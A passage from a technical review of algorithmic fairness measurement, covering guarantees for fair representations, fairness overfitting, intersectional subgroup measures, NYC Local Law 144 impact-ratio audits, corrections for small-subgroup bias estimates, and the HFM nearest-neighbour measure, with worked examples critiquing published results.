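With 10,000 people in each group, the limit is 6.6 points if σ equals L and 30 points if σ is half of L. If σ is a third of L, the limit exceeds 100 points, so it provides no guarantee. Gitiaux and Rangwala used σ = 0.015 in an accuracy test on the Adult dataset. If L were 1, the exponent would be over 2,000, so the evidence that such small amounts of noise help comes from the experiments, not the theorem.

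The theorems cover only yes-or-no attributes. One could compare subgroups two at a time, but the error would depend on the size of the smaller one. A subgroup of 100 people would by itself add at least 20 points to the limit.

### Fairness with a stated probability

A developer may prefer to choose the acceptable gap and risk of failure in advance. Luo, Hoag and Thomas (2023), in *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees*, introduced a method called FRG for this purpose. The user chooses a maximum gap ε and a failure probability δ, and FRG then works in three steps:

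1. It splits the training data into two parts.
2. It uses the first part to train an encoder that keeps as much of the record as possible and seems likely to pass a fairness test.
3. It tests the encoder on the second part. If the upper confidence limit on unfairness is low enough, it returns the encoder. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

FRG tests only one encoder per run, because testing several until one passed would let an unfair encoder through by chance. It guarantees that at most a fraction δ of runs will return an encoder from which some classifier could produce a gap above ε. Runs that return no encoder count as successes. So if δ is 10% and only 20% of runs return an encoder, half of those encoders could be unfair without violating the guarantee.

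The 2023 version tests an upper bound on I(Z; A) and uses Gupta and colleagues' theorem to convert the allowed gap into nats. On Adult, with sex as the attribute, a gap of 20 points gives a limit of 0.0044 nats, a quarter of what the elementary bound would allow. The limit is hard to meet because the tested bound, which comes from Song and colleagues, also counts harmless information. FRG kept violations below 10%, but the gaps were close to zero and predictions from the representations were relatively poor.

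Luo and colleagues therefore also tried much looser limits. For a gap of 8 points on the Adult dataset, they used 0.32 nats, about 450 times what the theorem allows. The looser limit kept violations to at most 10% and predictions improved, but they acknowledge that the formal guarantee no longer holds.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, dropped mutual information from the test. They instead train a separate adversary on the first part of the data and measure the gap in its predictions on the second. A t-test gives a confidence interval for that gap, and the encoder passes if the whole interval lies between −ε and ε.

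The guarantee now assumes that the adversary is optimal, so that no other classifier could produce a larger gap. The t-test accounts for chance in the measured gap, but it cannot correct for a weak adversary. The test also assumes independent data and enough people for the estimates to be approximately normal.

An adversary trained to predict the sensitive attribute can miss the largest gap in acceptance rates when groups differ in size. Suppose two thirds of people are men, and a representation has two equally common values. At one value 60% of people are men, and at the other 73% are. The most accurate adversary predicts "man" every time, so its predictions show no gap between men and women. But a classifier that accepts everyone with the second value accepts 55% of the men and 40% of the women. Giving both groups equal weight in the adversary's training would fix this.

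Luo and colleagues tested the 2025 version of FRG on Adult, a Californian income dataset and Heritage Health, with δ at 10% and 20 training sets for each setting. FRG returned an encoder at least 90% of the time and stayed within the allowed gap at least 90% of the time. Most of the six competing methods exceeded the limit more often, even after tuning on validation data, and especially when the later task was to predict the sensitive attribute. FARE, which certifies representations with a limited set of outputs, also stayed within the limit, but its certified bounds were often several times larger than the gap the user wanted.

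Twenty runs can only roughly confirm a failure rate of 10%. A method with a true failure rate of 20% would still show two or fewer failures in twenty runs about a fifth of the time.

For attributes with more than two values, both versions define unfairness as the largest gap between any two groups. The 2023 experiments included ethnicity in face photographs, using the looser limits. The 2025 experiments included marital status with five values, with allowed gaps of 16 to 48 points. Neither set of experiments tested a joint attribute, for which test set size would be a serious obstacle. In the 2025 experiments, the test used 10% of the training data, or about 2,700 people on Adult. A 1% subgroup would have about 27 members, and a rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 10 points. FRG would then usually return no solution unless the user allowed a very large gap.

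### Fairness overfitting

Testing on separate data matters because training can fit fairness to the particular people in the training set. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, study how much larger the average parity gap is on new data than on the training data. They bound this difference using mutual information of another kind, I(W; V), which measures how much the trained model's parameters W reveal about the training records V. The records here include people's features and sensitive attributes but not their labels. In its simplest form, with n₀ and n₁ people in the two groups, the bound is

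√[(n/2) × (1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2))² × I(W; V)]

The bound depends heavily on the group sizes. If the parameters contain one nat of information about 1,000 people, the bound is 9 points for two groups of 500, 24 points for groups of 900 and 100, and 189 points if the smaller group has only ten members. For equalized odds, the corresponding bound depends on the size of the smallest combination of group and label.

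A neural network's parameters can reveal far more than one nat of information, and the amount is hard to calculate. Laakom and colleagues therefore derive a tighter bound. They draw people in pairs and toss a coin to decide which member of each pair goes into the training set. The bound then depends on how much the difference between two fairness scores reveals about one of the coin tosses, which is at most 0.693 nats. It is practical to compute, and in their experiments it followed the actual difference closely. However, it still requires an estimate of mutual information, so the calculated bound is only as reliable as the estimator used. Of the four estimators they compared, one proved the most robust.

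On COMPAS, with sex as the sensitive attribute, every tested method had a larger parity gap on new data than in training, particularly when training records were few. Compared with ordinary training, some fairness penalties made this difference smaller, while others made it up to twice as large. Each result combines 1,050 training runs.

The bound is lowest when the groups are equal in size, which led Laakom and colleagues to try filling half of every training batch from each group. They applied this to three methods: DiffDP, which penalises the parity gap directly; HSIC, which penalises a kernel-based measure of dependence; and the Prejudice Remover. The parity gaps on new data from COMPAS, in percentage points, were:

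| Method | 250 people, ordinary batches | 250 people, balanced batches | 2,500 people, ordinary batches | 2,500 people, balanced batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDP | 5.6 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| HSIC | 10.1 | 5.9 | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| Prejudice Remover | 12.8 | 10.6 | 13.6 | 12.6 |

Laakom and colleagues describe the improvement as consistently about tenfold, which is true of DiffDP and HSIC with 2,500 people but not of the Prejudice Remover, whose gap shrank by only 7%. Less overfitting probably doesn't explain most of the gain. Overfitting is worst when data are scarce, yet balancing reduced DiffDP's gap by 25% with 250 people and by 88% with 2,500. Balanced batches may instead improve the penalty's estimate of the gap at each training step.

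## Measures that compare outcome rates between subgroups

An auditor of a finished model can start by comparing the rates of favourable decisions across subgroups. With two groups, there is only one parity gap, the difference between their rates. Four subgroups have six pairwise gaps and 40 have 780, so a single score requires a rule for combining them.

### Six measures on one table

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, give admissions figures for an imaginary university, which they adapted from medical data on kidney stones. If their two genders are women and men and their two races are orange and green, the figures are:

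| | Applicants | Admitted | Admission rate | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange women | 87 | 81 | 93.1% | 12.4% |
| Orange men | 270 | 234 | 86.7% | 38.6% |
| Green women | 263 | 192 | 73.0% | 37.6% |
| Green men | 80 | 55 | 68.8% | 11.4% |
| Everyone | 700 | 562 | 80.3% | 100% |

Women do better than men within each race, but men do better overall (82.6% against 78.0%). This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because three quarters of the women are green and most of the men are orange.

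Six common measures give these scores:

| Measure | Definition | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | Highest subgroup rate minus lowest | 24.4 points |
| Average pairwise gap | Average difference between two subgroups' rates, over all pairs | 14.5 points |
| Summed deviation | Sum of every subgroup's distance from the overall rate | 38.0 points |
| Lowest-to-highest ratio | Lowest subgroup rate divided by highest | 0.74 |
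| Differential fairness ε | Largest log ratio between two subgroups' rates, for any outcome | 1.51 |
| Subgroup unfairness γ | Largest product of a subgroup's share and its distance from the overall rate | 0.027 |

For yes-or-no decisions, the average pairwise gap is the average imparity that Kang and colleagues used to test InfoFair. The kernel density method penalises the summed deviation.

An attribute that has no effect on decisions can change some of these scores. Suppose the university also records whether applicants were born on an odd or even date, and this splits every subgroup into equal halves with the same admission rate. The summed deviation doubles to 76 points, the average pairwise gap falls to 12.4 points and γ halves. The largest gap, the ratio and ε stay the same.

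### Differential fairness

Molina and Loiseau call Foulds and colleagues' ε "intersectional unfairness". For any outcome, two subgroups' rates differ by a factor of at most e^ε. The measure covers rejections as well as admissions. The largest log ratio for admissions is 0.30, but the university rejects 31.3% of green men and 6.9% of orange women, a ratio of 4.53, so ε is ln(4.53) = 1.51.

The definition extends the 80% rule, a US guideline under which a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' rates of a favourable outcome counts as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio of 0.8 corresponds to ε = 0.223. Foulds and colleagues replace the fixed threshold with a sliding scale and apply it to every outcome.

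ε also limits how much a decision reveals about a person's subgroup. By Bayes' rule, learning the decision changes the odds between any two subgroups by a factor of at most e^ε. There are 80 green men and 87 orange women among all applicants, and 25 green men and 6 orange women among those rejected. Learning that an applicant was rejected therefore raises the odds of a green man over an orange woman by a factor of 4.53, which equals e^ε in this example. Mutual information averages such changes over everyone, whereas ε depends only on the largest.

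Like parity on the joint attribute, a limit on ε for the joint attribute also applies to every subset of the attributes. In the admissions data, ε is 0.23 for gender and 0.87 for race, both below the 1.51 for gender and race combined. The limit still holds when Simpson's paradox occurs.

### Weighting by size

Subgroup unfairness comes from Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. "Fairness gerrymandering" is their name for checkerboard patterns. Their measure multiplies each subgroup's distance from the overall rate by the subgroup's share of the population and takes the largest product:

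γ = max over a of pₐ × (distance of rₐ from r)

Unlike ε, γ can increase when the auditor adds larger groups to the list. Green women score highest of the four subgroups, at 0.376 × 0.073 = 0.027. Green applicants as a whole score 0.49 × 0.083 = 0.041, so the auditor has to list every larger group they want to protect.

Kearns and colleagues weight by group size so that the error in estimating γ depends on the size of the whole sample and the complexity of the list of groups, not on the size of the smallest group. They also explain that the list needs limits because every imperfect model is unfair to the group of people it misclassifies, so requiring fairness towards every conceivable group would rule out every imperfect model.

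Finding the worst subgroup, or auditing, is a prediction problem. Suppose a model accepts half of all applicants, and one subgroup has unfairness γ. Someone who knows only whether each applicant belongs to that subgroup can guess the decisions with accuracy 50% plus 2γ. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing and this kind of prediction are equally hard. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm solves either in the worst case when the groups are combinations of yes-or-no attributes. Ordinary learning methods still worked well enough for auditing in their experiments, including one with 18 sensitive attributes.

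Weighting by group size makes unfairness to a small minority count for less. Foulds and colleagues consider a model that accepts 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. If the minority's share of the population is p, the model's weighted unfairness is 0.7p(1 − p), which is 0.175 for a minority of 50% and 0.007 for a minority of 1%. In both cases, ε is ln 8, or 2.08. They also found that larger groups tended to have higher unfairness scores on the Adult income data.

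Their training experiments on COMPAS point the same way:

| Model | Accuracy | ε | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.0% | 0.90 | 0.062 |
| Penalty on γ | 69.0% | 0.83 | 0.017 |
| Penalty on ε | 68.6% | 0.21 | 0.015 |

Penalising γ barely changed ε, while penalising ε reduced both. On Adult, penalising ε reduced performance more, lowering accuracy from 83.9% to 81.1% and the F1 score from 0.60 to 0.47. On the same dataset, the same model had an ε of 0.43 when Foulds and colleagues averaged its predicted probabilities, and 1.60 when they counted its decisions.

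### Impact ratios under New York City's Local Law 144

New York City requires employers to publish rate comparisons of this kind under Local Law 144 of 2021, which regulates automated tools that employers use for hiring and promotion. According to *New York City set to enforce AI law* (Mobley and Flanagan, 2023), the law took effect on 1 January 2023, final rules followed on 6 April, and enforcement was planned from 5 July.

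Under the rules, an independent auditor calculates an impact ratio for each category of people by dividing the category's selection rate by that of the most selected category. For tools that produce scores, the share of people with scores above the median replaces the selection rate. The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for every combination of the two.

If the admissions figures described a hiring tool, the ratio would be 0.94 for women compared with men and 0.82 for green applicants compared with orange ones, both above the 80% threshold. In the combined categories, the ratios would fall below it, at 0.78 for green women and 0.74 for green men. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the results but sets no minimum ratio.

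The rules also let the auditor leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the rare-subgroup example, the audit could therefore omit the 1% subgroup, whose impact ratio is 0.2.

The law remains in force, but enforcement has been weak. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, has committed to adopting most of the audit's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told companies to expect more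 aggressive enforcement from the department in general. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

### The choices behind a single score

Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Base Metric*, break the construction of a score into three steps:

1. Compare each subgroup either with every other subgroup or with the overall rate, using differences or ratios.
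2. Combine the resulting gaps. The options include the sum, the maximum, the root of the summed squares, an average that gives more weight to the larger gaps, and the proportion of gaps above a threshold.
3. Decide whether some gaps should count for more than others.

They also list mutual information as a rule that skips the comparison step.

Weights can be proportional to subgroup size, which reduces noise, or to its inverse, which gives small subgroups more influence. They can also reflect how much two subgroups differ in their sensitive attributes. An auditor might regard a gap between young white men and older non-white women as more serious than the same gap between young white men and young white women, who differ only in sex.

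Every rule gives a perfect score when all rates are equal. The disagreement concerns everything else, as four hypothetical models for four equally large subgroups illustrate:

| Subgroup rates (%) | Largest gap | Average pairwise gap | Summed deviation | Largest deviation | Gaps above 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 90, 90, 10 | 80 | 40 | 120 | 60 | 3 of 6 |
| 90, 90, 10, 10 | 80 | 53 | 160 | 40 | 4 of 6 |
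| 90, 63, 37, 10 | 80 | 44 | 106 | 40 | 3 of 6 |
| 90, 50, 50, 10 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 5 of 6 |

The largest gap is the same for all of these models. The last model is the fairest by summed deviation but the least fair by the number of gaps above 30 points. The first model, which sets one subgroup apart from the rest, has the highest maximum deviation but one of the smallest average gaps.

Monnier and colleagues found similar reversals in their own set of profiles, each with a lowest rate of 10% and a highest rate of 90%. They then trained seven standard models on the Adult dataset and compared true positive rates across ten subgroups formed by sex and race. Each model was the fairest under at least one rule. A support vector classifier ranked fairest by largest gap but least fair by every threshold rule, while a decision tree did poorly on sums and maximums but had the fewest gaps above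 20 percentage points. All the rules used the same measured rates, so sampling noise can't explain why they disagree, though it could account for some of the apparent differences in fairness between models.

The rules disagree more when there are more subgroups. Monnier and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of rates and compared the rules' rankings of them using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings. With four subgroups, the correlation between two rules ranged from 0.73 to 0.87, meaning they ordered about 7% to 14% of pairs differently. With eight subgroups, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.79, or about 11% to 26% of pairs. The rates of real models may be more or less alike than these random ones.

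Most existing work uses the largest gap between subgroups by default. Duong and Conrad, in a 2024 study of discrimination measures, report that Indrė Žliobaitė favoured the maximum after discussions with legal experts. Monnier and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the harm. For COMPAS, their concern is that one subgroup bears a much higher risk of wrongful detention, and they suggest measuring the proportion of gaps in false positive rates that exceed a high threshold. This measure does not fit their stated concern with the worst disparity well, because it treats a gap just above the threshold the same as a gap of 80 percentage points. For Adult, their concern is widespread inequality, and they suggest the sum of all pairwise gaps.

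### Why small subgroups inflate the scores

*Measuring and Mitigating Bias for Tabular Datasets with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Duong and Conrad, 2024) illustrates the checkerboard with a dataset of four people. An old man and a young woman receive the favourable outcome, while an old woman and a young man do not. The largest gap in outcome rates between subgroups is 100 percentage points. Deciding all four cases by coin toss would also produce a largest gap of 100 points in 14 of the 16 possible results.

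*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that all the measures it examines, including the largest gap, the ratio of highest to lowest rate, the average deviation and the variance, are too high on average, even if the model treats every subgroup identically. This is because chance differences between the observed rates increase the score, as they do in plug-in estimates of mutual information.

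One simulation has 5,000 people in 100 equal subgroups, all with a true rate of 80%. Each subgroup has 50 members, so its observed rate has a standard error of 5.7 points. The largest gap between the 100 observed rates would average about 28 points, although the true gap is zero. A model can therefore look less fair by language than by age only because there are more languages than age bands.

For the variance of the rates, the average error has an exact formula:

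average observed variance = true variance + average of σₐ²

where σₐ² = rₐ(1 − rₐ)/nₐ is the sampling variance of subgroup a's rate and nₐ is its number of members. Lum and colleagues estimate each σₐ² from the data, subtract the average, and replace a negative result with zero. In the admissions data, where the smallest subgroup has 80 people, this only lowers the standard deviation of the four rates from 11.4 to 10.9 points. In the simulation, it removes the whole of the apparent variation on average.

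Confidence intervals need a second correction. Auditors often obtain them by bootstrapping, drawing new samples from the existing data and recalculating the score each time. This resampling adds more random variation, so Lum and colleagues subtract roughly twice as much. They tested how often 95% intervals contained the true variance when 100 equally sized subgroups had true rates spread from 10% to 90%. The intervals contained it 15% of the time without correction, 68% with the single correction, and 95% with the double correction. When all true rates were equal, only the double correction produced intervals that ever contained the true variance.

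The correction can change an audit's conclusion. On Adult, the uncorrected intervals indicated definite differences in true positive rates between races and between age groups, but the corrected intervals included zero. The data therefore cannot establish a difference, though the model may still be unfair.

The method fails for the smallest subgroups. In a subgroup of one person, the observed rate is either 0% or 100%, so the estimate of rₐ(1 − rₐ)/nₐ is always zero and the correction subtracts nothing. Lum and colleagues note that many combinations of race and ten-year age band in the Adult dataset contain a single person.

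Ratios also fail when a subgroup has no acceptances, because the observed ratio is zero and ε is infinite. Foulds and colleagues therefore add a small number α to the count of each outcome. Suppose a subgroup of ten has no acceptances and the highest acceptance rate elsewhere is 50%. With α = 1, the subgroup's estimated rate is 1/12 and ε is 1.8. With α = 0.1, the estimated rate is about 1% and ε is 3.9, so the score depends heavily on an arbitrary constant. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019) also found that the point estimate of ε could be unstable in practice.

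### Tests instead of point estimates

Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) conclude in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that point estimates stop being meaningful once subgroups are small enough. Even without age, they count 2,592 subgroups for a European audit with three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities.

They also object to the remedy of weighting by size. If the limit on γ is 0.01, a subgroup with less than 1% of the population has no protection, because even a deviation of 100 points, multiplied by the subgroup's share, stays below the limit. They add that such a measure discourages collecting more data on a subgroup, since a larger share gives the same model a worse (higher) score. For example, a model with 85% accuracy overall and 15% accuracy for one subgroup scores 0.007 if the subgroup makes up 1% of the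 data, and 0.14 if it makes up 20%. This objection to the measure's effect on data collection applies only if the auditor takes the shares from the sample. Kearns and colleagues use population shares, which do not change when more data is collected.

Himmelreich and colleagues propose asking whether a model works well enough for every subgroup, instead of equally well. Let m be a subgroup's observed accuracy, or another rate for which higher is better, and n its size. The 90% confidence interval is

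m ± 1.64 √(m(1 − m)/n)

The optimistic score is the lowest upper limit among all subgroups. It is the highest standard that the model could still be meeting for every subgroup, given the data. The pessimistic score is the lowest lower limit, a standard that the model very probably meets for every subgroup. If the four admission rates were accuracies, the optimistic score would be 77% and the pessimistic score 60%, both of which are the limits for green men. More data on green men would narrow the gap between the scores.

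Having less data can raise the optimistic score, because a subgroup with few records has a high upper limit. Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge this, although in their tests on standard datasets both scores tended to rise as they added data. They also acknowledge that the simple version does not correct for multiple testing. If 2,592 subgroups all exactly met the standard, about 130 would appear to miss it by chance. Their formula also fails for subgroups of one, in the same way as the variance correction, because the interval for a single person has zero width.

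Without the equality requirement, the score also no longer measures the difference between groups. A model that is 95% accurate for men and 72% accurate for women meets a 70% standard for both if the samples are large. An employer may reasonably want to know that the tool works for everyone, but a court or regulator looking for discrimination would want to know about the 23-point difference.

### Additive and intersectional discrimination

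Legal and social theorists use "intersectional" for discrimination that arises from a combination of attributes and that adding up the effects of each attribute cannot explain. Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, tested whether existing measures detect it. They generated five sets of 10,000 loan decisions, in which gender and race could influence approval both directly and through education, income and savings. The strengths of the direct effects were:

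| Dataset | Gender | Race | Gender and race together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Additive | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Intersectional | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Compounded | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.18 |

Kanubala and Valera applied four measures to the decisions. One was 1 minus the ratio of the lowest subgroup rate to the highest, and another was subgroup unfairness. The other two use log ratios. Slift compares the rates of two subgroups, and elift compares a subgroup's rate with the overall rate. Scores were lowest without bias and rose in order through single, intersectional, additive and compounded discrimination. Kanubala and Valera conclude that the measures respond more to additive effects than to interactions, and could therefore understate intersectional harm.

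The design does not support that comparison well. The effects differ in strength between datasets, so a higher score for additive discrimination may only mean that the additive dataset contained larger gaps. The "intersectional" dataset is also not purely intersectional by the paper's own definition, which requires zero gaps for gender and race separately. Its combined term affects only Black women, but this changes the averages for all women and all Black applicants. The low score without bias is partly due to rescaling, because the paper rescales each measure so that its lowest value across the five datasets is zero.

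With the strength held constant, the measures show no preference for additive effects. Here are three patterns with equal subgroups and the same highest and lowest rates:

| | Additive | Only Black women affected | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| White women | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Black men | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Black women | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Largest gap | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points |
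| Lowest-to-highest ratio | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Subgroup unfairness γ | 0.025 | 0.038 | 0.025 |

If anything, γ is higher when only Black women are affected. But the table supports another of Kanubala and Valera's findings, that the measures do not distinguish between forms of discrimination. All four measures rose steadily when Kanubala and Valera increased only the additive effects, and also when they increased only the combined effect.

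One reply is that a measure of unequal outcomes does not need to identify what form the inequality takes. In all three patterns, the largest gap correctly shows an auditor whether some subgroup fares worse and by how much. Foulds and colleagues, for instance, wanted a definition that protects every combination of attributes, and that protection does not require separating interactions from additive effects.

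The reply works for detecting bias but not for choosing a remedy, because neither the largest gap nor the joint information identifies which bias to look for. The form can also matter in court. Kanubala and Valera point out that European and US law often does not provide for claims that cannot be broken down into single attributes. They cite *Parris v. Trinity College Dublin*, in which age and sexual orientation together produced a disadvantage that neither would have caused alone.

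Kanubala and Valera call for causal methods that could separate the sources of discrimination. A simpler step is to report their own definition of the interaction next to the gap. With the four rates in the order of the table, it is

white men − white women − Black men + Black women

This contrast is 0 for the additive pattern, −20 points when only Black women are affected, and +40 points for the checkerboard. The result depends on the scale, much as synergistic information depends on the definition of redundancy. If the rates are 40%, 20%, 20% and 10%, being a woman and being Black each halve the rate, so there is no interaction on the ratio scale, but there is an interaction of +10 points on the difference scale. Because the contrast combines four estimated rates, it is also noisier than a single gap. Its standard error is about 1.4 times that of a gap between two subgroups when all four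 are equal in size and have similar rates, so more data is needed to establish the form of discrimination than its size.

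## Measures based on distances and on changed attributes

Comparing rates requires enough people in every subgroup, but two measures for trained models avoid this requirement. The harmonic fairness measure via manifolds (HFM) uses distances between people in different groups. Discriminative risk is the share of predictions that change when an auditor alters people's sensitive attributes.

### Nearest neighbours in other groups

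Bian, Luo and Xu (2024), in *Does Machine Bring in Extra Bias in Learning?*, treat each person as a point whose coordinates are the non-sensitive features and the outcome. If a model treats similar people similarly, everyone should have a close neighbour in another group. For one sensitive attribute, the calculation has four steps:

1. For each person, find the nearest person with a different value of the attribute, using the non-sensitive features and the true label to measure distance.
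2. Take the largest of these distances (for maximum HFM) or their average (for average HFM), and call it D.
3. Repeat both steps with the model's predictions in place of the true labels.
4. Compare the two results:

HFM = log [D(predictions) / D(labels)]

The published scores are consistent with base-10 logarithms, so the examples here use base 10. A positive score means that the groups are further apart under the predictions than under the labels.

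Here are five people with one non-sensitive feature, a test score between 0 and 1. The model makes one mistake, rejecting the qualified woman D:

| Person | Score | True label | Prediction | Nearest distance with labels | Nearest distance with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (man) | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| B (man) | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| C (man) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
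| D (woman) | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| E (woman) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Maximum | | | | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Average | | | | 0.16 | 0.58 |

With the true labels, the woman nearest to A is D, who is also qualified and scored only 0.1 less. After the model rejects D, no accepted woman is left, and the woman nearest to A is about 1 away. Maximum HFM is log(1.00/0.20) = 0.70 and average HFM is log(0.58/0.16) = 0.56.

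Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, list lower HFM values as fairer. By that standard, no model can score better than one that makes the same prediction for everyone, because differences in outcome can only add to the distance between two people, and a constant prediction removes them. In the example, accepting all five people lowers the average distance to 0.12 and the average HFM to −0.12.

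For yes-or-no outcomes, HFM also ignores which outcome is favourable. A model that accepts all unqualified people and rejects all qualified ones leaves every distance unchanged, so its score is zero.

The size of a score depends on the number of features. Suppose the person furthest from the other group is at a distance of 3 from it, counting only features. A difference in outcome can raise that distance to at most √(3² + 1²) = 3.16, so maximum HFM cannot exceed 0.023, however unfair the model is. Scores from datasets with different features are therefore not comparable.

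### A faster search

Comparing everyone directly takes a number of steps proportional to n², where n is the number of people. In a version of the Adult income data with 20,380 men and 9,782 women, there are 199 million pairs to check for sex alone. Bian and colleagues reduce the cost to the order of n log n by searching along a line:

1. Multiply each person's outcome and features by random weights and add them up, which gives one number per person.
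2. Sort the people by this number.
3. For each person, calculate the true distance to at most m₂ people on either side who have a different value of the attribute, and keep the smallest.
4. Do this for two perpendicular sets of weights, repeat the whole procedure m₁ times, and keep the smallest maximum and the smallest average.

The search can miss the nearest neighbour, so the estimated distance may be too high but never too low. The algorithm therefore keeps the smallest result.

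HFM's original settings are m₁ = 25 and m₂ equal to twice the base-10 logarithm of n, rounded up. For the Adult data, these settings allow at most 900 distance calculations per person, or 27 million in total. For a dataset of 118 people, they allow up to 500 per person, which is more than a direct comparison would need, so the method saves time only on large datasets.

The search works well if the nearest neighbour is much closer than everyone else. When one person is ten times as far away as another, the chance that a random projection reverses their order is below 10%, but it is about 50% when the two distances are nearly equal.

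HFM's designers also prove a guarantee for people spread evenly through the space. The chance that an estimated distance is more than α times too large is at most about

(c · n^(1/(k+1)) / m₂)^m₁

where k is the number of features. They conclude that more features make the search more reliable, because n^(1/(k+1)) shrinks. But c also depends on k, since it contains 1 divided by the volume of a ball of radius 1 in k + 1 dimensions. In 50 dimensions that volume is about 2 × 10⁻¹³, so the limit is normally far above 100% and guarantees nothing.

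The evidence that the estimated distances are accurate is therefore experimental. With several attributes, Bian and colleagues report a correlation between estimated and exact distances of 0.97 for the maximum and 0.98 for the average. These correlations are high, but HFM depends on small differences between two distances. If the search overestimates only one of them by 1%, the score shifts by 0.004, which is larger than many published scores.

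### Scores on five datasets

HFM's designers tested it on five public datasets. Ricci has 118 candidates for promotion in a fire department, Credit has 1,000 loan applicants, and Adult has 30,162 people. The other two come from ProPublica's data, with 6,167 people for reoffending and 4,010 for violent reoffending. In each of five runs, they trained on 80% of the data. These are results for LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees:

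| Dataset | Attribute | Accuracy | Parity gap | Maximum HFM | Average HFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ricci | Race | 99.6% | 31.1 points | 0.0000 | 0.0016 |
| Adult | Race | 83.4% | 4.0 points | −0.0185 | −0.0170 |
| Adult | Sex | 83.4% | 8.9 points | −0.0033 | −0.0073 |
| Reoffending | Sex | 70.1% | 18.6 points | −0.0017 | 0.0051 |
| Reoffending | Race | 70.1% | 18.9 points | −0.0050 | −0.0154 |
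| Violent reoffending | Sex | 83.9% | 0.2 points | −0.0054 | −0.0560 |
| Violent reoffending | Race | 83.9% | 0.1 points | −0.0013 | −0.0785 |

On Credit, the maximum scores were −0.0026 for sex and −0.0021 for age, and both average scores were about −0.007.

Ricci has by far the largest parity gap, yet its maximum HFM is zero. The model reproduces the recorded promotions almost perfectly, so the distances computed with predictions and with labels are almost the same, and their ratio is about 1. HFM measures only what the model adds to the 31-point gap already in the records. ApproxBias' *Getting started*, the guide to the HFM software, describes the HFM result as "extra discrimination introduced in the learning procedure".

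A developer can use such a score to check whether training increased unfairness, but it can badly mislead an applicant or a regulator. If past managers promoted people unfairly, a model that copies their decisions exactly gets an HFM of zero.

These are presented as test results, but the Ricci figures fit the training data. Training sets contain 95 of the 118 people, and one error in each of two runs out of five would give exactly the reported accuracy of 99.58%, with a standard deviation of 0.58 points. Test sets of 23 or 24 people cannot produce those figures. A model usually reproduces its training labels better than new ones, which makes an HFM score near zero more likely. Another Ricci result does fit test sets of 23 people. Its accuracy was 97.4% and its average HFM was −0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.027, so the score is weak evidence of how the model treats new candidates.

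The model for violent reoffending had the lowest average scores. Its F1 score was 0.02 because it predicted that almost nobody would reoffend. This is close to a constant prediction, which HFM always rates as the fairest possible.

### Several attributes and the checkerboard

For several attributes, maximum HFM uses the largest distance found for any single attribute, and average HFM uses the mean of the average distances. Both combine the distances before the division, so the attribute with the largest distances can hide a change in another. Suppose the maximum distance for sex is 3 with both labels and predictions, while the distance for race rises from 1 with labels to 1.4 with predictions. HFM for race alone is 0.15, but the combined maximum HFM is log(3/3) = 0. In experiments on Credit and both ProPublica datasets, the combined maximum score equaled the score for one of the two attributes.

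Bian and You defend handling attributes separately because merging them multiplies the number of subgroups and therefore the computing time. But HFM could use the merged attribute with little extra computation, because the search for each person would only have to skip members of that person's own subgroup. HFM's designers found the ProPublica data slow to process and attribute this to its six race categories, compared with five in Adult. A likelier reason is that the ProPublica data has 401 columns after preprocessing and Adult has 98, so each distance takes about four times as long to calculate.

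HFM can fail to detect a checkerboard pattern. Suppose all applicants have identical non-sensitive features, and the model invites 60% of each of two opposite subgroups and 40% of each of the other two. Every man is then at distance zero from some woman with the same prediction. The same is true of orange and green applicants, so D(predictions) is zero for both attributes.

Merging sex and race would not help, because an invited orange man still has an invited green woman at distance zero. The problem also arises without a checkerboard pattern. If everyone has identical features and a model accepts 99% of men and 1% of women, both outcomes still occur in both groups, so all the distances are zero. HFM measures whether people lack a similar counterpart with the same outcome, rather than whether acceptance rates differ.

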